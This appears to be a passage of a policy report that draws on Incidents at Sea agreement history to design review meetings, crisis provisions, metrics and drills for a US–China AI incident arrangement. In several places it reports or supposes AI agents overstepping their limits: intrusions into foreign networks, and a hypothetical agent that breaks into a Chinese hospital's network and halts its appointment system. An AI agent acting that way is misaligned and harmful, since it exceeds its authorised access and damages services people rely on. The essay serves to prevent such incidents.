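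The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If that limit kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold between annual reviews, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. Over three months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8, to some 48 hours.

Such growth can make a rule out of date before the next review. Suppose the two governments agree that a person must check an agent's work at the end of each task. At first, the agent could do up to three or four days' worth of skilled human work between checks. A year later, it could do almost seven weeks' worth under the same rule, taking many more actions before anyone checks them.

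METR's figure measures ability, so a tenfold increase does not mean ten times as many incidents or ten times the damage, and the pace may change. But the figure is a good reason to doubt that delegates could write detailed rules for AI agents one November and leave them unchanged until the next.

Quarterly meetings have their own drawbacks. Engineers need time to investigate, and if a full account of an incident is due within 30 days, a case from the last weeks of a quarter will not be ready. Senior officials are unlikely to travel four times a year, and their deputies may lack the power to agree to anything. More meetings also give an angry government more opportunities to cancel one.

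The best arrangement would combine quarterly meetings of technical staff with an annual meeting of senior officials. The technical staff would meet by video if necessary, close finished cases and look for repeated faults. The senior officials would settle disputes, change the list of incidents that the agreement covers and judge whether each side had kept its promises. They would also have to let the technical staff adjust certain figures between annual meetings, such as how often a person must check an agent. Without that authority, the quarterly meetings would only add items to the annual agenda. Urgent warnings would still go through the reporting channel.

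### What the US–China dialogue would need

The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could become such a review, but by mid-November neither government had said whether participants would examine the incidents reported through the new channel. Examining them matters most, because otherwise officials could hold a general discussion of AI risks every year without reviewing the incident notices.

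The two governments would also need a written duty to meet, with a fixed month and alternating hosts. Otherwise, each meeting would depend on somebody deciding it was worth holding. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler argues that INCSEA had more authority than the later military agreements with China because Warner and Gorshkov signed it for their governments, while the Chinese agreements bound only a defence ministry. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered that ministry to break off contacts. An AI agreement has an even greater need to bind the whole government, since the evidence may come from a company, a hospital or a network defence team that no defence ministry controls.

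Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He could open the annual meeting, but they should not run the working sessions. Both also deal with trade, and a delegate who has to defend tariffs will find it harder to admit a software failure the same day. The heads of the two reporting offices would be better placed to lead. They should exchange case files at least a month ahead, keep chip disputes off the agenda, and sign a confidential record that lists each promised change, the person responsible and the due date.

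A first meeting could start with one already public case from each country, such as the leak of Chinese data through Kimi, which Bessent has described, and one of the intrusions into foreign networks by American AI agents. Neither delegation would have to reveal a new embarrassment, and each would learn whether the other had brought people who could answer its questions.

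## Keeping the agreement in use when relations worsen

The two navies had held only one annual review when the 1973 Arab-Israeli war brought their fleets close to fighting each other. Over the next half-century, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the shooting down of an airliner and Russia's war in Ukraine also strained relations. Crews mostly kept to INCSEA's rules during the Cold War crises, but the annual meetings were easier to interrupt. Neither navy appears to have announced one since May 2021.

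### The Arab–Israeli war of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The United States supplied Israel, the Soviet Union supplied the Arab states, and both sent more warships to the eastern Mediterranean. On 24 October the Soviet Union warned that it might act alone to enforce a ceasefire, and early the next morning the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide.

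The White House had ordered the American fleet to stay in small, fixed areas south of Crete to avoid suggesting that the United States was about to join the war. This made the ships easy targets. Soviet ships and submarines kept the three American carriers within missile range, while American ships and armed aircraft kept the Soviet missile ships targeted. On 25 October the Soviets could have opened a battle by firing about thirteen missiles at each carrier. The next day they began a week-long exercise with the carriers as mock targets, which looked almost exactly like the start of a real attack. Whichever side fired first would have gained a large advantage.

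Soviet crews broke INCSEA in small ways, aiming guns and missile launchers at American ships, firing flares at aircraft and shining searchlights at night. But they did not repeat the close-quarters harassment of the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and they stayed out of American formations. The American carriers used the agreed signals when they manoeuvred. No American and Soviet ships collided in the Mediterranean. A Soviet bomber and an American fighter collided over the Norwegian Sea at about the time the 1973 war began, but both landed with slight damage and Moscow apparently made no diplomatic protest.

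In *Cold War at Sea*, Winkler counts the 1973 Arab–Israeli war as the first major test that the agreement passed. Goldstein and Zhukov, in *A Tale of Two Fleets*, use newly available Russian sources to argue that the US–Soviet naval confrontation during the war was more dangerous than most people realised. That makes the absence of collisions more impressive, but it also means that luck may have played a larger part. It also helped that neither government wanted to join the war, that they exchanged messages often, and that American commanders were careful. INCSEA reduced the risk of a collision or close pass that a nervous captain might take for an attack, but it did nothing about the missiles that made the situation so tense.

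The rules also worked without help from either capital. Captains already had them in their orders, so Washington and Moscow did not have to contact each other first. Kissinger later wrote that the two fleets had met off Crete and "started milling around there", which suggests he did not know how closely they were targeting each other.

### The *Harlan County* and the review of 1980

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following spring, the US Navy sent the *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet forces practise hunting submarines. According to Winkler, the Americans counted six Soviet violations of INCSEA between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April.

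The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Because of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials had already considered postponing it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Now Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, was also thinking of postponing it. On 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay in case Hayward wanted one.

M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against delaying the review for two reasons. The Soviets could claim that the delay had breached the agreement and that the two sides now had to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so the *Harlan County* incidents were a reason to hold it. The first argument had force because the Soviets still wanted fixed minimum distances, and a renegotiation would have let them reopen the question. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and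 two weeks after Foley's letter the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the incidents. Winkler records no Soviet apology or promise, so the clearest result is that the meeting took place.

The Americans showed their displeasure through the social programme instead. They declined lavish outings outside Moscow but accepted a dinner from the Soviet vice chief, and their ambassador gave a reception in return. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. This argument was convenient for them but also useful, because it let them discuss ships without defending the war.

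The plainer format lasted into the Reagan administration. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow, but the talks from 1981 to 1983 were cordial. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman as saying in 1983 that this part of Soviet–American relations was "getting better rather than worse".

### The search for KAL 007

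On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island, killing everyone on board. American and Japanese ships began a recovery operation, and the Soviet Navy tried to obstruct them. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, whom Winkler quotes, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

The United States protested through the INCSEA channel. Foley, who had prepared for a postponement three years earlier, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. By his account, the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and the Soviets stopped.

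The complaint was narrow enough to handle through the channel. Naval officers could not settle who was to blame for shooting down the airliner, but the US Navy could ask the Soviet Navy to keep its ships out of the way without asking it to admit anything about the shooting. Japan could not complain in the same way because it had no such agreement with Moscow until 1993.

At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviets conciliatory. They openly discussed their conduct during the search, and he thought the two sides restored confidence. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, attributed the Soviets' attitude to the prestige the agreement gave their navy among the country's armed services.

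All of this evidence comes from American officers looking back, and Foley did not say how soon the obstruction stopped. But these officers had little reason to flatter the Soviets, and their accounts agree.

### The cancelled talks of 1985

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army. The next naval review was due in Washington that year. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded by removing all social events and informal activities from the programme. He gave the Soviets no official reason and did not consult the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The US Navy objected. The Soviets then withdrew, and the talks did not open.

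Senior American and Soviet officers still met after the killing, holding an unannounced meeting on 12 April, reportedly to discuss the shooting and how to prevent another, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Winkler writes in his dissertation that INCSEA became the only direct contact between the two militaries as relations soured. "Only" is slightly too strong given the April meeting, but INCSEA did provide regular contact, and officers also used it to raise other concerns.

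The difference from 1980 was probably how much the Americans cut. In 1980 they gave up the outings but kept a dinner and a reception. In 1985, as hosts, they offered only the working sessions. If Melanson was right that Soviet naval officers valued the agreement for the status it gave them, they would have taken this as an insult to the navy, even though the man who shot Nicholson was not a sailor.

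The navies may have made up the lost session later in 1985. The 2012 meeting was the fortieth annual review, according to a photograph caption in Winkler's article, and that number is right only if every year since the first review in 1973 is included. But whoever numbered the reviews may have counted years rather than meetings.

### Meetings with Russia, 2014 to 2021

After Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, American law restricted cooperation between the US and Russian militaries. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, lists these limits among the obstacles to a revised INCSEA. He also mentions breaks of several years in the reviews but does not date them. If the count of forty reviews by 2012 is correct, a long break most likely occurred between 2012 and 2016, with Russia's annexation of Crimea as the obvious cause.

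On 12 April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the ship was about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base. The passes gave the Americans a chance to collect photographs and video for the next review. The two sides met in Moscow on 8 June, and the Russian defence ministry said they had discussed the actions of ship and aircraft crews.

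This time the behaviour continued, with close passes to the *Porter* and an American patrol aircraft in 2017. In 1983 the Soviet Navy could stop obstructing a search because the obstruction served only a short-term purpose. The passes of 2016 and 2017 were probably meant to make American forces less comfortable near Russian coasts, a longer-term aim that a review could do little to change.

The meetings nevertheless continued every year until 2021, except in 2020 because of the pandemic. US European Command announced the July 2017 meeting, and the US Navy announced the most recent known one, in May 2021. Relations were poor throughout, with American sanctions in force over Crimea and a dispute over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, so bad relations alone did not stop the meetings.

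### After the invasion of Ukraine

The United States halted communication between its military and Russia's shortly before Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). The halt was not complete. Winkler mentions that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Russian counterpart spoke for an hour that spring. In March the US Navy was still ordering its commands to report INCSEA violations in preparation for the next yearly meeting.

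That meeting does not seem to have taken place. The navies had routinely announced their meetings, so several years without an announcement probably mean that they held none.

The agreement appears to remain in force, since neither government has announced a withdrawal. Under its closing articles, INCSEA renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' written notice, so no minister has to sign a renewal or defend one in public. If neither side gave notice, it renewed in May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, and again in May 2023 and May 2026, during the war in Ukraine.

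Both navies therefore still have agreed rules, but they no longer hold the meeting where they used to correct each other. They have had much to discuss, including the American drone lost over the Black Sea in March 2023, although INCSEA did not cover it. In November 2026, CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war* described a surge of violent incidents there, some of them close to NATO territory. Washington and Moscow agreed to restore high-level military dialogue in February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, which may offer a way to resume the reviews.

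Denmark's experience suggests that starting an agreement in such conditions is harder than keeping one. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that the Danish government had refused to discuss an incidents-at-sea agreement, according to *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026), an article in a Russian government newspaper. The embassy complained of three dangerous approaches by Danish forces since August 2025. It said that a Danish helicopter had come within ten metres of a Russian warship in June 2026, and that a Russian corvette had fired two red flares towards another helicopter in September. This is only the Russian version, and the embassy had an interest in making Denmark look reckless. But Denmark still refused the offer despite the recent incidents. It may have thought that signing anything with Russia during the war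 would look like a concession. Britain, France and the other NATO members with older agreements did not have to decide whether to sign one during the war.

### Four provisions for a crisis

The US–China AI arrangement came out of a summit held while relations were improving. A drafter who wants it to last through a crisis could borrow four things from INCSEA's history.

Automatic renewal makes it easier to keep an agreement than to end it. The AI arrangement has no published term, so it cannot expire on a set date, but either government could abandon it without telling anyone. A new American president will take office in January 2029 and could stop sending officials. If the two governments signed a text with three-year terms and six months' notice, ending it would require a public decision, and the other side would have time to argue against it. Renewal keeps the text in force but does not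 ensure that the governments use it. INCSEA has presumably been renewed twice since the last announced review.

A fixed calendar protects the meetings. INCSEA requires consultations every year but does not set a date, and from 2016 to 2021 their timing varied between May, June and July. An official who wanted a delay could present it as a scheduling issue. An AI agreement should set the month and specify what happens if the host can't or won't receive visitors. The meeting could move to a neutral city, as the Pentagon considered in 1980, or take place by video, which might have saved the 2020 session.

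So far, the main steps in the AI arrangement have followed the leaders' timetable, from Beijing in May to Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. If the leaders cancelled their next meeting, no published rule would require the technical staff to meet without them.

An angry government can protest by cutting ceremony and keeping the working sessions, but the 1985 talks suggest that such cuts need a limit. The two sides could agree in advance on a minimum visit of working sessions, one dinner and one reception, and treat anything more as optional. The host should explain any cuts. In the AI case, the public has mostly seen ceremony, and the two governments have published little about the working sessions. They should settle those sessions first, so that either side can drop a joint statement or a minister's opening speech without ending the talks.

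The last provision would turn Cifrino's second argument into a rule, so that no lawyer would have to make it at the right moment. Either side could ask for a meeting of technical staff within fourteen days of a serious incident, and the other side could not cite the incident as a reason to refuse. Attendance would not be an admission of fault. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published such a rule, and Chinese practice has often been the opposite. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, the two militaries largely suspended contacts, even though they had the accident to discuss.

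Suppose Beijing cancels a summit over an American arms sale to Taiwan. Ten days later, an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network, and the appointment system stops working. Under the arrangement as published in 2026, Chinese officials might treat the AI dialogue as part of the cancelled diplomacy and wait for instructions before answering an American message. With these provisions, the engineers could meet by video within fourteen days while the ban on ministerial contact stayed in place. Beijing could then find out how the agent entered the network, even while refusing the customary courtesies.

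### When one side stops answering

A government can ignore all four provisions. The Soviets withdrew from the 1985 talks, the Americans halted military communication in 2022, and Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon in February 2023. Critics can reasonably object that a channel either side can close in anger will fail when both most need it. Cifrino's argument succeeded in 1980 because the Pentagon listened to him, but in 1985 Weinberger overrode the US Navy's objections.

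The objection is right about meetings but less so about INCSEA as a whole. The agreement's rules of conduct and signals worked in 1973 without a meeting or a message through the attachés. American crews still had those rules and signals in their standing orders when the invasion of Ukraine began, and a captain can announce a turn by flag whether or not the two governments are talking. The reporting channel can also keep working after relations become too poor for a meeting. In April 1980, the Soviet attaché was receiving protests while American officials debated whether to postpone the review.

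This answer helps the US–China AI arrangement much less. The arrangement's published parts are a dialogue and a channel, and neither works unless both governments take part. It has no public rules of conduct that would still work if one government stopped answering.

The two governments could reduce this weakness by agreeing on duties that each carries out alone. Companies would give their AI agents identifiers and keep records of what the agents did. An operator that found its agent in a foreign system would have to stop it at once. The reporting office would send a notice even if nobody had acknowledged the previous one, and would copy the team that defends the other country's networks.

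Such a notice would still be useful during a diplomatic freeze, because engineers can check the address and time it gives against their own records without replying. An angry government could order them to ignore the notice, but would then miss information about an intrusion into its own hospital.

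## Measuring whether the agreement works

INCSEA has been in force for more than fifty years, but its longevity doesn't show that it prevented collisions. The evidence that it made encounters safer is weaker than its reputation suggests, partly because nobody seems to have decided in 1972 what to count. Governments making an AI agreement could avoid that mistake by choosing what to measure before it takes effect.

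### From a hundred incidents to forty

The most often repeated figure is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. Pedrozo cites it as an example of both navies keeping their promises. His source is a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, the retired American admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China, rather than a naval record from the 1970s. Pedrozo opposed an agreement with China, so he had no reason to exaggerate INCSEA's success, but his figure is hard to interpret because he does not say who counted the incidents, which year the 100 comes from, or whether a low pass by an aircraft counted the same as a collision.

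The number of naval incidents counted can vary considerably with the definition used. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) defines a naval incident as an event that endangers a ship, people or the environment, excluding casualties and deliberate acts intended to cause harm. A near miss caused by poor steering would count, but the deliberate bumping of the *Yorktown* in 1988 probably would not. The second *Walker* collision, which holed both ships, might also be excluded, as a casualty. Under this definition, the count could fall to zero even in a year when two navies were ramming each other's ships.

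Winkler's 2017 history contains a much longer record. Bogart, in *Book Review*, reports that it lists some 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients from 1945 to 1972, and more than 300 incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces since then. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. At 100 incidents a year, the count would reach Winkler's total for 1945 to 1972 in less than three years, so Winkler and the source of the 100 figure must have counted different things.

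The counts of nine and seven also aren't directly comparable, because the later list includes China and INCSEA gave captains a reason to report events they might previously have ignored. Winkler's list shows that incidents continued after 1972, but not how much their frequency changed.

### Other reasons for the decline

Incidents had already fallen once without an agreement. Redden and Saunders, drawing on Winkler, describe a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, followed by a rise in 1970. American complaints were one cause of the drop, and Moscow's concern for its image after it invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 may have been another. If the two navies had signed INCSEA that summer, its supporters would probably have credited it with the quiet year that followed. If the figure of 100 comes from 1970 or 1971, when encounters were getting worse, some improvement was likely even without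 the agreement.

Détente arrived at about the same time as INCSEA, and better relations can calm encounters without new rules. After President Biden met President Xi in November 2023, the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command said that China had stopped its dangerous actions in the weeks after the meeting, according to Table.Media's *USA reports fewer incidents with China’s military* (2023). The two countries had not agreed on any new rules of conduct. A few weeks is a short test, but the change shows how quickly behaviour can improve when leaders want it to.

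Incidents can fall without an agreement, even while relations get worse. The US Navy counted 36 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Iranian forces in 2016, 14 in 2017 and none in 2018, according to WRAL's *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China*. This drop was steeper than the one from 100 to 40, yet the United States and Iran had no agreement like INCSEA, and the United States pulled out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018.

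The American and Soviet fleets may also have met less often in the years after 1972. The summary of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes "several benign years" before changes in American policy and strategy brought the ships into greater contact. Fewer encounters may therefore partly explain the calm of the 1970s. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this could matter.

| Invented example | Before | After |
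|---|---|---|
| Encounters in a year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Incidents as a share of encounters | 10% | 8% |

Incidents fall by 60%, from 100 to 40, but the rate per encounter falls only from 10% to 8%. If crews had behaved as before, 500 encounters would have produced 50 incidents. The drop in encounters therefore accounts for 50 of the 60 incidents avoided, and better conduct accounts for the other ten.

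Pedrozo doesn't give the number of encounters in the 1970s, so his figures can't show what share of them were risky. A rough estimate is possible for the United States and China today. In *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S*, Hu (2022) puts their encounters at more than ten a day and says that most are safe and professional. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since 2021, according to The Washington Times (2023). If that means about 90 a year, roughly one encounter in forty was risky. This rate gives a better idea of the danger than the count of intercepts alone. It is still crude, because Hu's figure includes ships while the Pentagon's covers only aircraft, and each figure comes from a side with a case to make.

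The agreement may also have reduced the number of encounters. McKinney's review, *Incidents at Sea*, recounts that at the 1988 annual review a Soviet admiral called the American voyages off Crimea "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and recommended that the United States back off, which it did as part of the 1989 settlement. If INCSEA's meetings helped end those voyages, it would be wrong to discount the drop in encounters when measuring the agreement's effect.

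### What the witnesses can establish

People who took part in the agreement nearly all say it worked, but the statements quoted here include no figures. John Warner, who negotiated it, wrote that it had succeeded in "greatly lessening the number of 'incidents'" (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). The US Navy wrote in a 2008 instruction that it had "greatly reduced friction" between the navies, according to *Incidents at Sea*, a post on the Federation of American Scientists website. Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade.

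Officers who read the complaints every year are still useful witnesses because they could tell whether the complaints were becoming milder, which a simple count would miss. But they could not tell what would have happened without the agreement, and they had reason to think well of their own work. The witnesses are also mostly American. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, and wonders whether Soviet officials believed, as the Americans did, that the other side was nearly always at fault. A Soviet count of American misconduct might have shown a quite different trend.

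The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave INCSEA a favourable early assessment in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, published in *International Security* in spring 1985. He had no part in running the agreement, which makes his verdict more independent than Warner's. But the reviews were private, so any outsider had to rely heavily on what naval officers chose to disclose. The article also appeared three years before the Black Sea bumping.

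Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, ranks INCSEA among the most successful confidence-building measures. He contrasts it with the MMCA, which he thinks did nothing to prevent or resolve the 2001 EP-3 collision. The comparison suggests that rules of conduct and frank consultation matter more than a promise to hold talks. But the different outcomes may also reflect different motives, since Moscow wanted fewer incidents in 1972 and Beijing may not have in 2001.

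Anthony and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that agreements modelled on INCSEA have spread and that incidents have apparently become more common too, and they call the effectiveness of the existing arrangements unclear. But both numbers could rise even if every agreement helped, because governments tend to sign these agreements when they expect trouble, and more navies now sail far from home.

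The most persuasive evidence for INCSEA comes from the 1980s, when détente was over and American policy was bringing the fleets closer together. Winkler's dissertation finds that conduct still remained correct and professional, "with small exceptions", which suggests that good relations and distance were not the whole explanation for the improvement since the 1960s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

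The fall in incidents from 100 to 40 may not be entirely due to INCSEA, since Soviet captains had gained more than a decade of experience on distant voyages and may have become better at handling their ships. The agreement probably did make encounters safer, but nobody can say by how much, so the fall should not be used to forecast what an AI agreement might achieve.

### What to measure in an AI agreement

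The number of crises would be a poor measure in the first few years, because crises are rare. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that an AI incident causes a serious confrontation between the United States and China. Even if an agreement had no effect, the chance of three years without a confrontation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and officials could easily credit the agreement for what was only luck.

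Aviation authorities have the same difficulty, since crashes are too rare to guide their daily work. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, describes a system with three tiers of measures. The top tier covers accidents and serious incidents. The second covers how well airlines and other service providers control the risks that lead to accidents, and the third covers how well the regulator does its job. In an AI agreement, the second tier would cover companies and armed forces, and the third would cover the two governments' reporting offices.

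Using several measures also makes it harder to report only a flattering one. BSEE (2024), the American regulator of offshore oil and gas, reported that the industry's overall injury rate fell by 42% in 2023, after allowing for Covid cases. But that year the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work more than doubled, and fires per platform and active drilling rig reached their highest level.

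Four measures would suit an AI agreement.

The offices should record both the time from the event to its detection and the time from detection to notice. The first delay was the longer one in the Medicare case. A company could make the second look shorter by reporting a later detection date, so detection should be dated from the first alert in the company's records, whether or not anyone read it. The offices should give the longest delay as much attention as the typical one, because a single notice that arrives months late could cause the confrontation the agreement is meant to prevent.

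One measure is the share of notices answered. The offices should count a duty officer's acknowledgement separately from a full reply. Otherwise, an office could score perfectly by acknowledging every notice and never explaining anything. Exchanging many trivial notices could also raise either side's score, so the offices should calculate a separate figure for serious incidents.

Counting repeat failures comes closest to the purpose of the naval reviews, which was to stop bad practices from recurring. After each incident, the operator would promise a specific change. The measure would be the share of later incidents whose cause an operator had already promised to fix. Technical staff from both countries would have to agree on the cause, because a company can make almost any failure look new by describing it in enough detail.

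**Results of drills.** These are the only way to test the channel in a year when nothing serious happens.

Incidents should also be measured against how much the systems were used. The offshore regulator, for example, reports losses of control over wells per million hours worked. The nearest equivalent for AI is the hours that agents spend acting on computers outside the company that runs them. If those hours quadrupled in a year while incidents doubled, the rate would halve. Companies may regard the hours as a commercial secret, but they could disclose only the growth since the previous year, which is enough to compare the two years' rates. The comparison would become less reliable as agents improved, because a faster agent can do more in an hour, including more damage.

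### Why reports may rise as safety improves

The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but officials are likely to misread it. For example, an agreement could make AI systems safer and also persuade operators to report more of what goes wrong.

| Invented example | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 50 |
| Share that operators report | 10% | 60% |
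| Reports | 10 | 30 |

Reports triple even though incidents halve, so a minister who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the agreement had failed. If he then demanded fewer reports, his staff could lower the count by discouraging companies from sending them. A low count can be equally misleading, as the US Navy's underreporting in 2022 showed.

A climbing club in Washington State provides a real example of the same pattern. The Mountaineers' *Org Level Incidents by Severity Through 4Q 2024* lists 87 reports in 2012 and 159 in 2024. Near misses and safety concerns, which had no entries before 2015, account for 65 of the 72 additional reports. Serious incidents rose only from 20 to 26, so members had probably begun to report things they used to keep to themselves. The number of serious incidents stayed between 19 and 29 in every year except 2020, when it fell to five, presumably because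 the pandemic kept people off the mountains.

Governments would not know the true number of AI incidents, but they could estimate it by comparing two lists of incidents to see how many appear on both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose that in the third year operators report 30 incidents, and network defenders in the affected countries independently find 20. If 12 of those 20 are also in the operators' reports, operators seem to be reporting 60% of incidents, which would imply 50 incidents in all. If operators had reported ten incidents in the first year, and defenders had found 20, two of which were in the reports, the same calculation would have implied 100.

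The method works only if defenders are as likely to find an unreported incident as a reported one. But both lists will tend to miss the intrusions that are hardest to detect, so the estimate will usually be too low. Comparing the lists would also reveal how well each side watches its own networks, so the governments might prefer to wait to compare them until the annual meeting, when engineers have had time to fix the vulnerabilities.

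### Testing the channel with drills

Exercises on military AI have so far focused on people's judgement. The Washington exercise of April 2025, for example, dealt with nuclear command. Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced a drill of the new incident channel.

A basic drill would be inexpensive. Twice a year, each office would send the other an unannounced practice notice, sometimes at night or on a public holiday. The notice might describe an AI agent that had stopped the cranes at a port. It would have to be clearly labeled as an exercise, because a convincing false alarm could cause the panic the drill was meant to prevent. The offices would record how long a person took to reply and whether the warning reached the engineers who would have to act on it.

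The offices should also test whether the two sides understand each other. In a drill, the senders could write down what each message was supposed to convey, and the receivers could write down what they took it to mean. Comparing the two versions could catch misreadings like the one in Swaine's crisis simulation. If they matched for 14 messages out of 20, the offices would know which six to reword.

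A good score in drills would not prove that the channel would work in a real crisis. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon in 2023 even though the phone line worked. Duty officers can answer a practice notice promptly because no leader has to approve the reply. At least some drills should therefore include the senior officials whose permission the staff would need, and record how long they take to give it.

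Larger exercises could also address what would have happened without the agreement, which the naval records don't show. Organisers could adapt the method of the 2023 workshop on uncrewed craft by giving only some teams the AI channel, then comparing how often teams with and without it retaliated before learning the cause of an incident. They would need many teams for a meaningful comparison, and players may be calmer than ministers because they risk nothing. But the exercises would separate the effect of the channel from the effect of good relations, which counts of incidents from the 1970s cannot do.
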